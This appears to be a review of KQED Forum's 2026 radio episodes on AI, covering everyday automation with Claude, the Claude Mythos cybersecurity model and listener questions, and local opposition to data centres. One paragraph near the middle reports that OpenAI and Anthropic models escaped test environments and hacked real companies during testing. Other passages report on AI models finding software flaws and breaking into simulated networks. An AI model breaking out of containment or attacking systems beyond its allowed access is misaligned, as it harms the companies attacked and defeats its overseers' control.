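Whether AI was a bubble depended largely on whether customers would find it useful. KQED's *AI is Changing Fast. How Are You Using It Now?* (2026), which aired in Forum's 9 a.m. hour on 26 February 2026, was about what they used it for. Alexis Madrigal spoke to three technology reporters: Nitasha Tiku, who had appeared twice in 2025; Maxwell Zeff of *Wired*; and Heather Kelly, formerly of *The Washington Post* and CNN.

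Unlike the earlier AI episodes, this one has a partial transcript. It stops at the first break, probably less than a quarter of the way through KQED's nearly 55-minute recording. Madrigal asked listeners how they were using the tools just before the break, so their answers are only in the recording.

### "Computer things"

Madrigal began by saying that many listeners distrusted the AI companies' motives, worried about the environment and believed that the biggest companies were forcing unwanted tools on the public. He sympathised, and had covered technology for too long to expect AI to be "harmless, utopian, or even necessarily a net good". But he thought many people outside the field had an outdated idea of what the tools could do. As a rule of thumb, he said, AI was "bad to very bad at human things", such as making art, writing interesting prose or surprising people with an insight. It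 was astounding at "computer things", such as summarising a huge dataset or writing a small program to connect two internet services, provided it had reliable documents and data to work from.

Madrigal gave an example from home, where he and his wife run a membership programme. Each new member needs a number and a row in an online spreadsheet, and Madrigal used to assign the numbers by hand. After Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, he asked Claude, the company's AI model, to write a program that would check for new members and update the spreadsheet. Claude then walked him through setting the program up on a cloud service and getting an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another. The couple had since automated about half a dozen household tasks this way. Once such a program works, it runs as ordinary software without Claude, and a mistake such as a repeated number is easy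 to spot.

Madrigal asked whether this saved time or just created different work. Kelly felt she was saving time, but she tended to fill it with another project, and she still had to check what the AI had done because "you can't fully trust it". On small jobs, checking can offset much of the time saved. If entering a new member by hand takes two minutes and ten people join each month, the program saves 20 minutes a month, so two hours of setup and checking would take six months to recover.

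Tiku blamed the busywork on companies that keep their apps incompatible, and welcomed anything that benefits users over the corporations that own the data. Claude only partly meets that standard, because people who connect all their accounts through it come to depend on Anthropic instead.

Zeff said people at technology companies and AI labs saw December 2025 as a turning point, because AI agents had become good enough to change how they worked. (An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.) Zeff gave the example of an engineer who wants to add a menu to a website. The engineer types the request in plain English, and the agent reads the site's code, finds where the menu should go and creates it. The job once took an hour or two but now takes a minute of typing, plus the time to review the result. Zeff thought that journalism, finance, law and medicine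 had not yet changed as much as programming.

Madrigal was struck that most Fortune 500 companies in a survey had reported no productivity gain from AI, yet months later the AI companies were saying that they no longer wrote code and were using Claude to build the next Claude. Both reports could be accurate, since most work at a large company isn't programming. The AI companies' claim was also good advertising, but it now has independent support. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research ("Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", November 2026).

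By the end of the year, Madrigal's rule of thumb no longer held, at least for insight. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", Retraction Watch, October 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. No document supplied in advance contained the answer. If mathematics counts as a computer thing because it is formal and symbolic, then surprising people with an insight is a computer thing too.

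A better rule may be whether a machine can check the answer. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, and it can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language. During training, a company can therefore reward a model for correct answers millions of times without asking anyone's opinion. A computer has no such test for whether a paragraph is interesting, so the company has to rely on people's ratings, which risk teaching the model to flatter. On this view, Madrigal was right about prose, but for a reason that does not apply to mathematics.

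He was also right that the tools are "not oracles". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. Kelly's point about checking also held up when OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

### Claude Mythos

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 21 April, Mina Kim hosted KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), an hour-long episode about Claude Mythos. Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave a limited version, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 technology companies, including competitors such as Google, so that they could find and fix the flaws in their own systems.

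Kim's guest was Alex Stamos, a lecturer at Stanford and chief product officer of Corridor, a San Francisco AI company. Stamos said Anthropic believed that Mythos could outperform the best human experts and had already found thousands of flaws, where earlier models had found dozens or hundreds. He treated this as Anthropic's claim, saying "if Mythos is that much better". He had firmer evidence about Claude Opus, a model already on sale, which had found a 23-year-old flaw in Linux, the software at the core of every Android phone and many cars and streetlights. Hundreds of engineers, and probably several governments' hackers, had read that code.

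Stamos dated the change to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, within weeks of the turning point Zeff had described for programmers. The two developments are closely related, because a model that can analyze a large program well enough to add to it can also find errors in it.

Kim asked why such a useful tool frightened people. Stamos replied that finding a flaw is one of the first steps in an attack, and that attackers were also using AI for later steps, such as moving through a network after breaking in. Skilled labour had limited how many attacks a group could carry out, and AI made that labour faster and cheaper. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write the patches that repair them. Stamos described the result as a race to fix flaws before an adversary finds them.

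Kim had also asked whether patches were easy to put in place, which Stamos did not really answer. Installing patches may be harder for defenders than writing them. A company can fix its code in an afternoon, but the fix doesn't protect a hospital or a city that has not installed it, and many of the streetlights and cars that run Linux rarely get updates.

Stamos thought the time available depended on open models, which he put six to twelve months behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A criminal who uses one of those companies' models leaves records on its servers that the police can get, but running an open model on a private computer leaves no such records. His estimate implies that open models would match the best public models of April 2026 between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a stronger argument for caution about open models than Forum's listeners had heard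 during the fight over SB 1047, when the danger was still mostly hypothetical.

Stamos was less convincing on whether AI was already causing harm. He reported a significant rise in serious attacks over the previous three or four months, but linked some of it to the war in Iran and said only that criminals were "possibly" getting help from AI.

The episode reached at least a few of the people whose software was at stake. That evening, Murray (2026) shared it in *Anthropic Mythos, Alex Stamos, KQED Forum*, a message to a mailing list for developers of NTPsec, a free program that keeps computers' clocks accurate. Murray commented, "Security is going to get interesting".

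### The listeners' questions

The partial transcript again ends at the first break, but on 24 April KQED published an edited version of the conversation with three questions that listeners had sent in writing. These are the only audience questions from any of these AI episodes that have been published as text.

One listener said there were no federal or state guidelines on models like Mythos and asked whether the government was close to acting. Stamos praised Anthropic more than he answered the question. He said that the Trump administration had come down on the company for being "too ethical", and that it was fortunate that the lab with the deepest ethical commitments had the best models for finding flaws. The listener was partly mistaken, because California's SB 53 had been in force since January, although it mainly requires disclosure. The federal government did act less than two months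 after the episode, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

Another listener asked why Anthropic had released Mythos at all if it could not yet handle a full release, and why it had publicised the model if it only wanted large companies to evaluate it. "Seems fishy," the listener wrote. Stamos disagreed. He said companies normally begin with a small group of testers, and that these testers would improve the model. If JPMorgan Chase found that a reported flaw was not real, for example, the correction would go into the training of the next version. He thought Anthropic sincerely wanted to get the flaws fixed.

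That explains why Anthropic brought in testers but not why it publicized the model, since a company can test a product quietly. An announcement could serve the public by warning everyone outside the group of 40 to hurry. It could also serve Anthropic commercially, because a model too dangerous to sell is a striking advertisement for the company's other models, and Anthropic sold shares to the public seven months later. The company could have had both motives. Its claims about the model's capabilities can be tested, and later results suggest that it wasn't exaggerating much.

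The third listener asked, "But what about me?" Stamos said individuals could do nothing about Mythos and that hackers still attacked ordinary people as they had in 2006, mostly through passwords reused across websites. He recommended a password manager with one good master password, which people could safely write down because "nobody can steal the password in your pocket from Russia". This is sensible advice for a person's own accounts, but it can't protect medical records held by a hospital.

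Kim herself raised the broadest objection, asking why, if these tools are so dangerous, anyone builds them and companies are free to do so. Stamos said the AI labs reason that the underlying ideas are "just math" and already public, so somebody will build the tools. They conclude that a developer who can do so responsibly should get there first and use the lead to repair software. He said an atomic bomb needs uranium and a huge industrial base, while AI "just requires laptops and graphics cards".

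The comparison is wrong for the most capable models, because training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford and which governments can find and regulate. The comparison fits better a year or so later, when others have worked out how to get similar results for less money. So the argument supports using a short lead well, but it does not show that the lead had to be so short. Every lab that considers itself responsible can give the same reason for going faster.

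### What happened next

Two days after Kim's episode, Anthropic confirmed to KQED that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access" to Mythos through an outside vendor. It had found no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor's. The security of a limited release depends on every organisation with access, including the 40 companies' suppliers.

Kim had also asked whether Anthropic could restrict US Cyber Command to using Mythos for defence. Stamos understood that the command, which both defends American networks and attacks foreign ones, was testing the model. "I don't know. I don't think so," Stamos said, because the military probably ran Anthropic's models on a top-secret cloud where most of the company's staff could not see the records. The records that deter criminals therefore give Anthropic little control over how a government uses its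 models.

Stamos saw two possible futures. In the optimistic one, even superhuman models find only a finite number of flaws, all of familiar kinds, and defenders gradually eliminate them. In the pessimistic one, models invent kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, and people have to use AI to rebuild much of the software they rely on. He did not say which was more likely, and his own company no longer planned more than three months ahead.

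Some of the pessimistic view has evidence behind it. In July Anthropic reported in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. Mathematicians have always tried to break codes, so these kinds of weakness are not new. But a weak code is much harder to deal with than a programming mistake, because everyone who uses it has to switch to another one.

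His warning that AI would take over the later steps of an attack also looks right. "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A real company might have resisted the attack better, because nobody was actively defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models some extra access. In April, Mythos Preview had only just become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

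In the published parts of the conversation, Stamos talked about people misusing AI. By August, the models' own behavior was also a problem. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and broke into another company, and how Anthropic disclosed days later that its own models had also hacked companies during tests. The attacks went unnoticed at first. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a human mistake had connected them to the internet.

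Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED it was fair to call the OpenAI incident "scary". His case for the bill in 2024 had not depended on an AI acting on its own. The bill covered that possibility, but only for damage far greater than any reported in the OpenAI incident.

### Data centres and other subjects

No known Forum episode covers these incidents or that autumn's calls to slow AI development, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Forum may well have discussed both, since the known record for the second half of 2026 is limited. The show returned to the subject of data centres several times.

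On 10 April, *AI Data Center Opponents Fight Back at Local Level*, an episode of Kim's hour, brought together two reporters; Steve Padilla, a state senator who wanted more oversight; and Sebastian Rucci, a developer who argued that data centers bring jobs. Rucci's company was behind a project in the Imperial Valley, in the far south of the state. The episode was a more direct confrontation than the reporters' panel on SB 1047.

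Madrigal discussed the subject on 22 June in KQED's *Bay Area Communities Resist Data Center Boom* (2026). His first guest was Britt Smith, a resident of Gilroy, south of San Jose, whose previous political experience was in high school. Amazon had first approached the town about a distribution centre. In December 2025 it began building a 436,000-square-foot data centre instead, and Smith learned of the change from neighbours' Facebook posts. City staff had approved the data centre without a council vote, under rules last updated in 1981. The signs at the site were only in English, although Smith estimated that about 40 per cent of residents mainly speak another language at home.

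Madrigal asked whether Smith objected to AI or to this building. Smith said "a bit of both," but gave reasons that were mostly about water and electricity. Amazon had promised to use recycled water, but there was no pipe to bring it from the treatment plant, and the area already had frequent power cuts. Smith accepted that the city probably could not stop the project and wanted a residents' committee to hold Amazon to its promises.

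Hema Sivanandam, a local newspaper reporter, described similar anger in Pittsburg, north-east of Oakland. In 2024 the council there had approved the first phase of a data centre on a former golf course. More than 80 people spoke at a council meeting in June. Nearby Oakley had stopped taking applications until 2027 while it wrote new rules.

A city that refuses a data centre does not reduce the demand for AI, and Madrigal noted that about half of Americans now use chatbots. The developer may build in a poorer town with fewer objectors instead. But if enough towns refuse, construction becomes slower and more expensive everywhere, which gives residents a power over the AI industry that they don't have when a lab decides to release a model.

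Forum also broadcast *How Data Center Backlash is Reshaping Politics*. KQED lists the episode without a date, but it probably aired in early autumn because it appears among episodes on the governor's race and the women's basketball play-offs. The title was accurate for local politics. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026).

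Kim devoted another hour to Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. One guest said the pope does not oppose the technology but wants it to support workers rather than deskill or surveil them. Kim asked listeners whether they were Catholic or worked in AI, and whether the pope's warnings should affect how companies develop it.

KQED covered the Musk v. Altman trial, the year's biggest local AI story, on programmes other than Forum. Elon Musk had sued, alleging that Sam Altman and OpenAI's other founders had abandoned their promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The case went to trial in Oakland that spring, and Musk lost. *Inside Elon Musk and Sam Altman's Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) and *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* both featured Rachael Myrow, Forum's frequent guest host. No Forum episode on the trial is known.

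Madrigal also started *Dream Machines*, a separate KQED podcast with the novelist Robin Sloan, about AI's effects on music, science and the distribution of wealth, among other subjects. It gives him more time for AI than Forum can, but listeners don't phone in.
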